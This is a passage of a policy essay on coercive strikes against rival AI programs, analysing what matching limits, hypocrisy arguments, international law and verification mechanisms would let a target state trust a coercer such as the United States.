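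B has some historical reason to worry about this. Otto von Bismarck deliberately built a reputation for restraint after defeating Austria and France. His successors undermined that reputation, which Cebul and colleagues credit with delaying an alliance between France and Russia. Qaddafi made his bargain in 2003, and eight years later, when the United States and Britain both had new leaders, their air power helped to topple him.

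How much the power shift problem undermines a matching limit depends on how much dominance is worth, and experts disagree about that. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with a massive AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. If he is right, A has less to gain by cheating a nuclear-armed B, and B can still punish it afterward. This would not reassure a target without nuclear weapons. In another chapter, Karl Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology, so B might fear a disarming first strike that A could never carry out.

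Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. They doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone a decisive advantage. If adversaries are unsure whether the United States could get one, or would abuse it, a modest gain in confidence may be enough to keep them from attacking. The reassurance might need to last only until they catch up. But a coercer should expect less benefit from this uncertainty, because B has already lost hardware to A and is likely to assume the worst about what A would do with a larger advantage.

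### Which limits would survive this objection?

In Patell and Guest's model, A always ends up with a decisive advantage unless B goes to war first, and the remaining question is whether A uses it. A matching limit could keep A from gaining that advantage, but only if it restricts what A can do for as long as it lasts. A standing cap on the chips A may use for frontier training would meet this condition, but a six-month halt would not if A could then resume at full speed while B was still rebuilding, because a state seeking dominance would gladly wait six months.

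The limit also has to leave A far enough from dominance that B has time to react. Suppose B needs four months to notice a violation and respond. If the limit keeps A two years away from a decisive lead, B can punish a violation long before A gets there. If A is only six weeks away, it can get there before B responds, and B may never be able to punish it. The longer distance also helps if A's government changes. A new leader who wanted dominance would still have two years of forbidden work ahead, so B would not have to predict the character of A's future leaders.

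B's response should not depend on A's concern for its reputation, which is what a dominant state could most easily do without. B's ability to restart its own program or retaliate would be a better guarantee. If B had dismantled everything during the pause, it would have little left to respond with. B would also need confidence that A's known systems stayed within the limit and that A had no secret ones, which Patell and Guest consider extremely difficult to verify.

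A stricter limit burdens an honest coercer more. In the worked example, the burden on an A with limited aims could rise from 1 to just under 4 before A would refuse the limit. If the limit is strict enough, a dominance seeker might accept and keep it because it would no longer gain by cheating. B would then be safe while the limit lasted, but would not have learned what A wants. That would be enough for most of B's purposes, though B would have to keep watching.

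MAIM's ban on intelligence recursion would let A get close to a violation. A could openly build everything a recursion requires and not break the rule until the last step. B would then have only the months that Hendrycks expects a recursion to take.

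## What would count as a matching limit?

A matching limit could mean that both states follow the same rule, bear the same loss, or keep the same relative position. These differ when one state owns much more hardware. Suppose A has 10 units of computing hardware, B has 2, and both double their hardware every year. If both promise never to own more than 20 units, A has to stop growing more than two years before B does. If they instead promise to add no more hardware, A keeps five times as much as B for as long as the promise holds.

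### Limits on what a state may develop

The most familiar candidate is for both states to accept the same ceiling on the computation used to train any one model, like the 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar worldwide ceiling as a "Compute Pause Button". A can no longer use its extra hardware to train a bigger model, so B gains a chance to catch up, and A loses much of the benefit it bought the hardware for.

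A state seeking dominance could do a lot without breaking this rule. Unless the ceiling also covers existing models, A could keep any it had already trained above the limit, while B might have none. A could also use its spare chips to run many permitted experiments at once. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on training does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving models that use the same amount of computation. A would probably find more of those improvements than B, since it can run more experiments. Scher and colleagues pair their ceiling with restrictions on research, which would close part of this loophole.

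Another candidate is for both states to accept the same ban on an activity, such as intelligence recursion. The idea has some support among the people whose work it would restrict. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. A ban would protect B from the most sudden way of falling behind. A would give up a great deal if it were months from a recursion and almost nothing if it were years away. As under MAIM, a state seeking dominance could openly prepare for a recursion while the ban lasted.

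### Limits on how much hardware a state may own

Three more possible limits restrict hardware directly: a freeze at present levels, a fixed ratio between the two sides, and equal loss, in which A shuts down as much hardware as it destroyed.

If A starts with 10 units of hardware and B with 4, and both double their hardware every year, they will have 40 and 16 after two years without a strike. If A strikes at the start and halves B's hardware to 2 units, B will grow back to 8 over the same two years unless B freezes too.

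| After the strike | A's hardware after two years | B's hardware | Gap | A's size relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has no limit | 40 | 8 | 32 | 5 times |
| A freezes, B rebuilds | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.25 times |
| Both freeze | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 times |
| A keeps to the ratio before the strike | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2.5 times |
| A shuts down 2 units, then grows | 32 | 8 | 24 | 4 times |

A one-sided freeze helps B most. B would overtake A about four months after the two years were up, so A would give up its lead as well as its growth. A mutual freeze, though it looks fairer, makes the effect of the strike permanent and leaves A with the same relative lead as if it had accepted no limit. A dominance seeker would therefore strike first and then propose a mutual freeze.

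The ratio before the strike was 2.5 to 1. To restore it, A could switch off half its hardware at once, or stay at 10 units for a year until B had rebuilt to 4. B regains its relative position and some protection against another attack, because every unit A destroyed would lower A's own allowance by 2.5. The Washington Naval Treaty set similar ratios for battleships.

A state seeking dominance could cheat B without breaking any rule by choosing which date's ratio to use. If A persuades B to accept the 5-to-1 ratio that existed after the strike, A may own 40 units when B owns 8, which is what it would have had anyway. A ratio also lets both programs keep growing, so it suits a coercer that feared falling behind better than one that feared the technology itself.

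Equal loss has the advantage of being quick. If A switches off 2 units, the gap after two years is 24, the same as without the strike, but A is 4 times as large as B instead of 2.5 times. If A switches off half its hardware, matching B's loss in proportion, the outcome is the same as under the old ratio. Either way, A takes the loss only once, so it could scrap its oldest chips, count them as part of the cost of the strike and buy better ones.

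### The example at real scale

The hardware gap between the United States and China is wider than the one in the example. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

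At that scale, the United States would give up very little by matching a loss chip for chip. If China lost about 27,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a third of Horinger's capacity, the United States could match the loss by switching off less than 3% of Colossus 2. The record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, the research group Cottier and Bye write for. At that rate, the record grows by about 27,000 H100-equivalents in roughly a week.

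National totals are less lopsided. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. But the assumption that both sides double every year is generous to China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than double its capacity about a year and a half earlier. If the target rebuilds this slowly, the coercer has to hold back for longer.

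A hardware advantage also has to be converted into a lead in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post, equates ten times as much computing power with a lead of one to two years. If smaller advantages scale the same way, the strike in the example would extend A's lead from about 5–10 months to about 8–17 months.

How a country divides its chips also matters. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that AI progress depends on how much computing power a country concentrates in a single project. It notes that Google, probably the American company with the most chips, had only about 15% of the world's advanced computing power. A could obey a freeze on its national total and still build a far larger project by merging its companies' hardware. A freeze or a ratio would therefore need a second limit on the size of the largest project.

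### A limit on use but not on development

A could also keep building whatever it liked and promise never to use it against B. Patell and Guest study such promises. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave.

This limit would require the least sacrifice from A, which would keep its lead, its research and all the civilian benefits. B would gain a promise about powers that A does not have yet, and a state seeking dominance could keep that promise until it had them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. A working guarantee would give B much of what it wants from a limit on development, but some of the most promising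 mechanisms depend on technology that nobody has built.

Even then, A would not be holding itself to the limit it imposed on B. A struck B's data center to stop B from building something, and a promise that only limits use would still let A build the same thing.

### How long must the limit last?

In the example, halving B's hardware set it back by one year. If A froze for six months and then resumed doubling, after two years it would have about 28 units and B would have 8, making A 3.5 times as large as B instead of 2.5 times. A would still have gained half a year from the strike. If A demands that B pause too, A's own limit has to outlast B's by as long as the strike set B back, because two pauses of equal length would leave the damage in place.

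In 2026 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong published a model of how far attacks on computing hardware would set back the American and Chinese programs. The model projects when each country would have enough computing power for a given level of AI, adjusting for better algorithms, then removes some of the hardware and measures the delay. It assumes that the damaged state keeps racing and pays to rebuild on its original schedule, so real delays could be much longer.

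The author roughly estimates a delay of one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence, because new hardware soon replaced the losses and better algorithms reduced the amount needed. These figures cover hardware alone, and they depend on forecasts of AI progress that could easily be wrong. If they are roughly right, a coercer that delayed its rival by three years and then paused for six months would still gain two and a half years on it.

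The model also shows why A might be unwilling to commit in advance to a three-year freeze. A damaged state could nationalize its surviving hardware and give most of it to its leading developer. In the model, a 90% transfer nearly canceled the delay from one fairly severe attack. After a lighter attack, the developer could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. B might then overtake A well before the freeze ended. Both sides would do better to tie the limit to B's recovery than to a date. A ratio does this automatically, but it gives B a reason to hide chips, since A's allowance rises with B's count.

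If both states keep buying chips, the longer a limit on training lasts, the faster a state could catch up by secretly breaking it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Gan calculates that a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two, because the same secret program would have more hardware.

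As that time shrinks, the leader has to watch more closely to catch a violation before it matters, so monitoring costs more. In Gan's main example, both countries can gain from the pause only until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates mean little by themselves. The model also describes A's worry better than B's, because Gan derives how fast a follower could catch up but assumes that a leader's secret advance would take 12 months to become decisive.

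Still, the two models imply different durations for A's limit. B needs the limit to last at least as long as the delay, which could be three years, but a pause on training alone may become too expensive to monitor before then. Limiting chips as well as training would ease this conflict, because hardware growth shortens the catch-up time in Gan's model.

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends much longer restraint. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the plan includes a five-year pause starting in 2035. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for not making a pause permanent: it would probably fall apart within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that someone would secretly build superintelligence.

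Someone also has to decide when the limit ends. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for raising the limit. Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, and it should give members time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building. Four months would be too short for a target recovering from a strike. If B still needed two years to rebuild, A could give notice, leave four months later and keep most of its advantage. B would need a notice period at least as long as the rest of its recovery.

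Finke also warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use the time until then to prepare. A fixed end date would give a dominance seeker good reason to stockpile chips and ideas.

### Coercers that lead and coercers that trail

A coercing state that leads its rival can often accept more restraint than it seems to be offering. In Gan's main calibration, a leader that is six months ahead can halt for 12 months before the follower catches up. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, close to Gan's assumption. A strike would give the leader still more time.

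The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It would stay ahead as long as it moved at least as fast as the follower could on its own research, which is about 13% of the leader's full speed in the same calibration. If A is ahead, it could therefore halt for six months, or cut its pace by four-fifths for longer, without losing first place. Neither should impress B much, because B would learn much about A's aims only from a limit that put A's lead at risk.

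The position changes if the coercer is behind. Suppose A has 4 units and B has 10, and A's strike halves B's hardware to 5. With no limits, A has 16 units after two years and B has 20, so A has nearly caught up. If A freezes alone, it has 4 units to B's 20, a severe setback for a state that was already behind. A mutual freeze leaves them at 4 and 5, a large gain for A. Equal loss is impossible, because A would have to shut down 5 units and owns only 4.

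In this case, B mainly worries that A will use the strike to take the lead, which A could do at once by destroying more than 60% of B's hardware. A limit that kept A from passing B would address most of that worry, and A could accept it without giving up anything it had before the strike. A trailing coercer may also be held back because, once it stops the leader, it has no one ahead whose ideas it can learn from. In Gan's calibration, its progress slows sharply as it catches up.

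A trailing state may therefore be able to reassure its target with a smaller sacrifice, but it is also less able to coerce by force. According to the paper that models attacks on hardware, a Chinese strike on the American program is almost infeasible, and even a successful one would probably leave China further behind if the United States retaliated in proportion.

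## Is it hypocritical to stop a rival from building what one is building?

Any of these limits would burden A, so A may first ask whether B has any right to complain. B would say that it does, because A attacked B's data center for doing the same work that A's own data centers were doing that week.

The charge of hypocrisy contains three claims. The moral claim is that a state has no standing to condemn or punish another for doing what it does itself. The evidential claim is that the inconsistency reveals the coercing state's motive, since a state that feared the technology would stop building it. The political claim is that a coercer with a double standard loses allies, legitimacy and compliance. One claim can be true when another is false. For example, a government might have a good moral defense and still lose allies who don't believe it.

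### Who has standing to blame?

Philosophers say that someone lacks standing to blame when facts about that person make the blame inappropriate, even if the accusation is true. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, give the example of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the law school entrance exam. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she doesn't deny that she cheated, but she calls him a hypocrite and asks who he is to blame her.

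Jeff's own cheating is not enough to disqualify him. On Fritz and Miller's account, he is a hypocrite only if he tends to blame other people for cheating but not himself, and has no good reason for the difference. If he felt properly guilty about his own score, he could still blame Kate. Their argument that a hypocrite loses standing runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to blame one another for wrongdoing because they are moral equals.
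2. A hypocrite makes an unjustified exception for himself, and so rejects that equality where the rule in question is concerned.
3. Anyone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.
4. The hypocrite therefore forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that rule.

They compare the hypocrite to a son who disowns his family and comes back years later to demand his inheritance. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, arguing that anyone who blames another person commits himself to examining his own conduct. He also argued that a hypocrite shields himself from criticism while exposing others to it, as if his interests mattered more than theirs.

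By this standard, A is a hypocrite if it condemns B's training runs as reckless, excuses equally reckless ones at home and has no good reason for treating them differently. Better safeguards might be such a reason. A might also avoid hypocrisy by admitting its fault. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who believes lying is wrong, feels awful whenever she lies and keeps doing it out of weakness. They don't consider her a hypocrite. A government would be in Nina's position if it called its own program reckless and admitted that it lacked the nerve to stop first, but governments rarely make such admissions.

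These accounts are about people and may not apply to states. A state, for example, can claim to act for others. *In Their Name*, a paper on whether unjust states may hold marginalized offenders to account, examines the idea that someone who holds others to account on behalf of a community keeps most of their standing despite their own wrongs. A could say that it struck on behalf of everyone a runaway AI would endanger. But nobody appointed A to do so, and if the two programs are alike, those people have as much to fear from A's systems as from its rival's.

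B gains less than it might think from showing that A is hypocritical, because B's other reasons to pause remain. Herstein (2017), in *Understanding Standing*, discusses President Erdogan of Turkey, who condemned Bashar al-Assad of Syria for using chemical weapons when Turkey's own army was suspected of using them. Herstein thinks that Assad could disregard Erdogan's demand but still had all his other reasons to stop. Similarly, B may ignore A's demand, but if B's system is likely to escape control, B still has that reason to pause. Herstein also allows the person receiving a hypocritical demand to overlook the hypocrisy, as a daughter might if she decided not to smoke because her parents, both smokers, asked her not to.

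### Does a hypocrite keep the right of self-defense?

A did more than condemn B, and losing the standing to blame does not remove the right to use force in defense. Suppose a man who often drives drunk is riding with a drunk driver. He is in no position to lecture the driver, but he may grab the wheel to avoid a crash. Fritz and Miller's argument applies only to his right to blame people for drunk driving, not to his right to protect himself.

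The hypocrisy argument is stronger against punishment than against prevention. If A imposed sanctions to punish B for what it had already done, the sanctions would express blame, and a hypocritical A would have a weak claim to impose them. The case for a strike that prevents a disaster does not depend on whether A is entitled to blame B.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this distinction in their reply to RAND, whose objection, they write, "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They add that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, to which a threat of sabotage can be a proportionate response. If they are right, A may coerce B even while building the same thing, but B can use the same argument against A. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote as evidence Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who both run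 American companies. If such plans amount to a bid for dominance, China may sabotage American data centers in self-defense too. MAIM allows this, so it doesn't involve a double standard. A coercer would be applying one if it claimed the right for itself and called B's counterstrike aggression.

The self-defense argument also depends on what B has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* distinguishes two grounds for harming someone. An attacker may be liable to defensive harm, which means he has no complaint if his victim inflicts it. Harming someone who is not liable can be justified only as a lesser evil, when the good achieved is far greater than the harm. A person harmed on this second ground keeps his rights, so many philosophers think he is owed compensation, and some think he may even fight back.

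If B was making a bid for dominance, A could argue that B's government was liable. That argument is harder to make if B was only careless, and harder still to apply to the people who lost their banking or email when the data center went down. A would have to justify harming them as the lesser evil, and would probably owe them compensation. Offering to pay would be unusual for a state bent on dominance, though the offer would cost A little.

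A may also have helped to create the danger. If B sped up its program because A was racing ahead, A is defending itself against a threat it provoked. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, describes how criminal law handles an extreme version of this, in which someone taunts another person into attacking so that he can kill the attacker in self-defense. The law mostly bars the provoker from claiming self-defense, on the ground that he has unclean hands. Most criminal theorists would instead allow the defense and punish him for setting up the situation.

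The theorists' approach suits A better. A's citizens did not choose the race, and barring the defense would leave them at B's mercy because of what their government and companies did. Allowing the defense would not excuse A for racing, because A could be justified in stopping B's recursion and still have been wrong to spend the previous five years making that recursion likely. Unlike the man who taunts his victim, A probably didn't race to get an excuse to strike, so it is also less at fault.

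### Does continuing to build reveal the motive?

When B challenges A's standing to blame it for building frontier AI, B may be questioning whether frontier AI is dangerous. Yaure argues in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* that people challenge a blamer's standing partly to work out whether the supposed wrong was wrong at all. B would expect A's leaders to behave differently at home if they believed that frontier AI might kill everyone.

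*Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, a forum post, argues that advice isn't wrong just because the adviser doesn't follow it, though its author admits to discounting such advice. People often fail to do what they believe is right, and the post adds that groups in particular need to be able to discuss better arrangements before anyone has adopted them. A fisherman who wants a catch limit can keep fishing until his village adopts one, because if he stopped alone he would lose his living and save few fish. His neighbors have no reason to doubt that he wants the limit, but they might start to doubt it if he sank one of their boats and went on fishing.

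A state that feared the technology could have other reasons to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe its supporters' argument that research on keeping AI under control may depend on having the most capable systems to study. A might therefore keep building to learn how to build safely. That would explain why a laboratory tests whether a model deceives its operators, but not why A would rush to put the model into weapons.

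A may also sincerely believe that its own intentions are better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the moral case for racing requires the winner's victory to be much better for the world. They report that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Sincerity answers the charge of lying, but it does little to reassure B. Even if B accepts that A's motives are idealistic, it would still learn that A's aims are not limited, because A wants to develop AGI first and trusts itself with the power.

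A's inconsistency is therefore evidence that it seeks dominance, though weaker evidence than the charge of hypocrisy implies. Suppose B starts with even odds that A's aims are limited. If a state with limited aims would keep building 70% of the time and a dominance seeker always would, A's continued training lowers B's estimate to about 41%. B would learn more by offering a joint halt with inspections good enough to remove A's fear of cheating. If a state with limited aims would reject that offer 20% of the time and a dominance seeker 90% of the time, a refusal would lower B's estimate from 50% to about 18%. These figures are invented, but a refusal should tell B more because a state that would have to stop alone has excuses for continuing that it loses once its rival offers to stop too.

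Sometimes B doesn't need to infer what supporters of coercion want, because they have written it down. An essay in Time by MAIM's proponents describes the proposal as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" as well as to prevent escalation and restrict rivals' ambitions. It also recommends expanding American cyberattack capabilities. An American reader could take the essay as a plan for stability, but a Chinese official looking for evidence of a bid for dominance could quote the line about advantage.

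### What do double standards cost?

Other governments may reject a coercing state's answers to the moral and evidential claims, even if those answers are good. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a single dominant power so often fails to get its way. She argues that this is partly because its power works better when others regard it as legitimate, and unrestrained hypocrisy undermines that legitimacy. But she also thinks judicious hypocrisy can be useful, because it lets a state preserve an ideal while sometimes acting on its interests.

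Such hypocrisy depends on other governments being willing to ignore it. In *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, a post that reproduces an article he wrote with Finnemore, Farrell (2013) argues that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden did damage less by revealing new information than by providing proof of what the United States was doing. Covert sabotage of an AI program would carry the same risk. A's allies might tolerate a rumor that A had ruined a training run in B while A's own companies continued their work, but a leaked order for the sabotage would force them to take a position.

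*More on US hypocrisy* includes a critic's reply to Farrell and Finnemore, who had written that nobody would listen when Washington distinguished its own hacking of military targets from Chinese theft of commercial secrets. The critic answered that the charge of hypocrisy is unfair if the two kinds of hacking really are different. He also doubted that American hypocrisy would change how other countries act. The first objection concerns whether A deserves the charge, but even an undeserved charge can lose A support. The second is more serious, since governments often complain about double standards and then cooperate because they need trade or protection.

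China's government has repeatedly complained about American technology policy. In October 2022, a day after the United States announced sweeping limits on sales of advanced chips to China, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused it of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. A year later, China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, along with technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In these statements, China mostly accuses the United States of wanting to dominate, a graver charge than inconsistency. China was responding to export denial, the mildest step a coercer can take. Because the statements are diplomacy, they don't show what Chinese leaders privately believe. China has itself restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need, so the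 United States can make a similar complaint.

Other countries may listen to China's complaint for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, the American political scientist Drezner collects grievances from outside the West, including an Indonesian commentator's remark that the West treats Indonesia as a pawn in its contest with China and Russia. Drezner concedes that in this instance Russian and Chinese propaganda about American hypocrisy contains some truth. A coercer with that reputation would start at a disadvantage if it asked Indonesia or Brazil to help enforce a limit on B.

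The charge also applies only to a state that claims to hold the principle. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* argues that standard accounts of hypocrisy in world politics assume that states largely share the same values. If A openly said that it meant to win and would stop anyone else from winning, nobody could call it a hypocrite, but it would confirm B's worst fear. If A wants B to believe its aims are limited, it has to appeal to a general danger, and that appeal exposes it to the charge.

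Still, a rule that a hypocrite enforces may be better than no rule. O'Brien and Whelan (2022) agree with earlier writers that some hypocrisy in politics is inevitable and not very worrying. Residents of a town would rather have a speed limit enforced by a policeman who speeds than no limit. If the danger is that someone will lose control of an AI, one-sided enforcement helps, because fewer programs means fewer chances of an accident. But it may also bring about a different danger, that one state will come to dominate the rest, because a rule against bids for dominance that applies to everyone except A makes it easier for A to dominate. B and the countries watching would have to decide which danger they feared more. Whether nuclear double standards have reduced cooperation in practice is a separate, empirical question.

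### What the law asks

Whether international law permits a state to use force against a rival depends less on whether the state is being hypocritical than on whether it faces an attack. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves their right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers and governments also accept some right to act before an imminent attack. They usually trace it to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such an act required a necessity that left "no moment for deliberation".

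A would have trouble meeting that test because a training run is not an armed attack, and the harm A fears might be months or years away. A missile strike would plainly count as force. A cyberattack that only slowed B's computers might not, although it could still break other rules. The Charter covers threats of force too, so the same objection applies to MAIM's threats of physical attack.

Some states claim that they may strike armed groups inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. A might borrow this doctrine and argue that B is unable to control its own AI, but that would stretch a doctrine that is already disputed. Terranova (2023), in a law journal note, suggests removing the "unable" part.

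Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may well become more tolerant of sabotage, but every state with a rising rival could use a general permission to attack dangerous research, and attacks could become routine.

None of this depends on whether A is building the same thing. Under Article 51, a state's right to defend itself doesn't depend on whether it has the same weapons it fears. International courts also haven't been receptive to the doctrine of clean hands, under which a claimant loses its case because of its own misconduct in the matter. The International Court of Justice said in 2023, in a case between Iran and the United States, that it had never recognized the doctrine as customary law or a general principle.

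*Tu quoque*, the plea that the accuser did it too, has been only slightly more successful. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that his own submarines fought in much the same way. The rules remained valid even though Dönitz was not punished for breaking them, which is close to the conclusion of the argument about standing to blame.

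A state that coerces a rival into stopping a program can face political pressure to accept similar limits on its own. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. The same resolution called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards, as Iraq had done, but Israel did not comply.

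### Three kinds of coercer

The strength of the hypocrisy charge depends on how A's program compares with B's. Suppose B's program has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophic loss of control, any risk from A's program is independent of B's, and A's strike would stop B's program completely.

| A's program | Risk if both continue | Risk if A stops B | Risk if A stops only itself |
|---|---|---|---|
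| As dangerous as B's (10%) | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Much safer (1%) | 10.9% | 1% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 0% | Not applicable |

If the programs are identical, A can remove as much danger by closing its own laboratories as by attacking B's, without hurting anyone. A defensive strike has to be necessary, so having a peaceful alternative weakens A's case more than its lack of standing does. A could answer that stopping alone would leave it exposed to B. That is a fear of losing the race, and B has the same fear about A. A would do better to offer to stop if B does, which would bring the risk to zero, and to use force only if B refuses.

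If A's program is demonstrably safer than B's, A has the reason for different treatment that Fritz and Miller's definition requires. A can then condemn B's carelessness without hypocrisy, and continuing to build no longer suggests that A was lying about the danger. But this addresses only the fear of accidents. An AI that reliably does what A wants is more useful for dominating B than one that might turn on A, so evidence that A is not reckless could make B more afraid of domination. B would also want to know why A bombed B's data center without first offering to share its safeguards.

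A coercer with no frontier AI program can most easily avoid the charge of hypocrisy, and it may also be the most willing to use force. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Such a state would have no frontier work to give up, so B would learn little from its restraint.

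B would also look at which programs the coercer left alone. Fritz and Miller extend their argument to people who unfairly exempt a friend. In their example, Olivia blames everyone for lying except Paige, with whom she is infatuated. They hold that Olivia loses her standing to blame, just as a hypocrite does. A country with no AI laboratories of its own would be in Olivia's position if it attacked China's data centers but never objected to those of its American ally.

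## How could the target check that the coercer is holding back?

B can't rely on a matching limit unless it can tell whether A is keeping it, though it can call A a hypocrite without inspecting any data centers. In an earlier example, a coercer with a lot to gain from B's trust would keep imitating an honest one unless B caught more than 80% of cheats. No country has built an inspection system for AI that could do this.

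Researchers who design verification systems usually assume either two equally powerful states that distrust each other or a leading state that wants to monitor the one behind it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States may not need international cooperation if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserve its lead. But after a strike, the state that lost hardware has to inspect the state that destroyed it.

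### Two tasks for the inspectors

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into two tasks. Once A had declared its large data centers and what it computes in them, B's inspectors would check that the declared computing stays within the limit, and that A does no undeclared large-scale computing. A could cheat at a declared site by lying about what it ran there, or by describing a forbidden run truthfully and hoping the inspectors don't notice that it broke the limit. It could also run a secret project on a declared site's spare capacity, or build a secret site.

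State A needs only one gap in B's monitoring to cheat. Suppose B would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of secret sites. If A cheated, it would build a secret site, and B's chance of catching it would be about 20%, however much B had spent on watching declared sites.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that secret sites are hard to rule out because A can show B a data center but not every place without one. Chips are finite, so the more of A's chips inspectors can account for, the fewer A can have left for a secret project. Data and algorithms can't be checked this way, because A can copy them without leaving much trace.

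### Checking the declared data centers

Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips, look for hidden rooms and leave tamper-evident cameras behind, as nuclear inspectors do. But they can't see what the chips are computing, because a rack used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

Power meters may show roughly whether a site is training a model or running a finished one, because the two load the chips differently. Baker and colleagues consider this too coarse to verify a limit by itself. If A is allowed to train small models but not large ones, B learns little from knowing that a site is training something. Harack and colleagues add that such classification is unreliable even when nobody is trying to hide anything, and A could run dummy work to disguise the pattern.

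A more exact method is to repeat some of the training. A would keep its training code and data, along with copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would pick segments at random, rerun them on chips they trust, and see whether the results roughly matched. If A had faked 1% of the segments, 161 random checks would give B an 80% chance of catching at least one fake, and 300 would give it a 95% chance. These odds hold only if a rerun always exposes a fake. A clever developer might fabricate records that pass, so Baker and colleagues want further tests for forged data and code.

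Repeating the declared work shows that A did it but doesn't rule out undeclared work. To check for that, inspectors could compare the power and time the declared work should have taken with what the site used. But A could hide a secret project within the comparison's margin of error. At a site the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2, a 5% margin would be enough to hide the work of more than 50,000 H100 chips.

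Network taps would narrow that margin. These devices copy a random sample of the data that chips send each other, so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers can attach simple versions to existing equipment, but capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigning some of the hardware beside them. Inspectors would also need the key to any encrypted traffic.

The two states could restrict the network instead of watching it. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can serve customers. Harack and colleagues describe "fixed set" policies, under which chips could communicate quickly within a small group but only slowly with chips outside it. A could then sell AI services from the site but couldn't train a frontier model there. The restriction fails if developers learn to train efficiently over slow connections,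 and Harack and colleagues assume they will. It is also badly suited to stopping an intelligence recursion, since thousands of AI researchers could run on separate small groups of chips and send each other only their results.

In principle, the chips could supply the most complete evidence. Security features inside each chip would sign a record of the code and data it used, and inspectors would check the records. Baker and colleagues doubt that current features could withstand a determined state. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification.

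B would have further reason for doubt if A is the United States, because an American company designed most of the chips in question. B would be relying on its attacker's suppliers to report a violation. B would find it easier to trust a separate device that both sides have taken apart and examined.

### Looking for hidden chips

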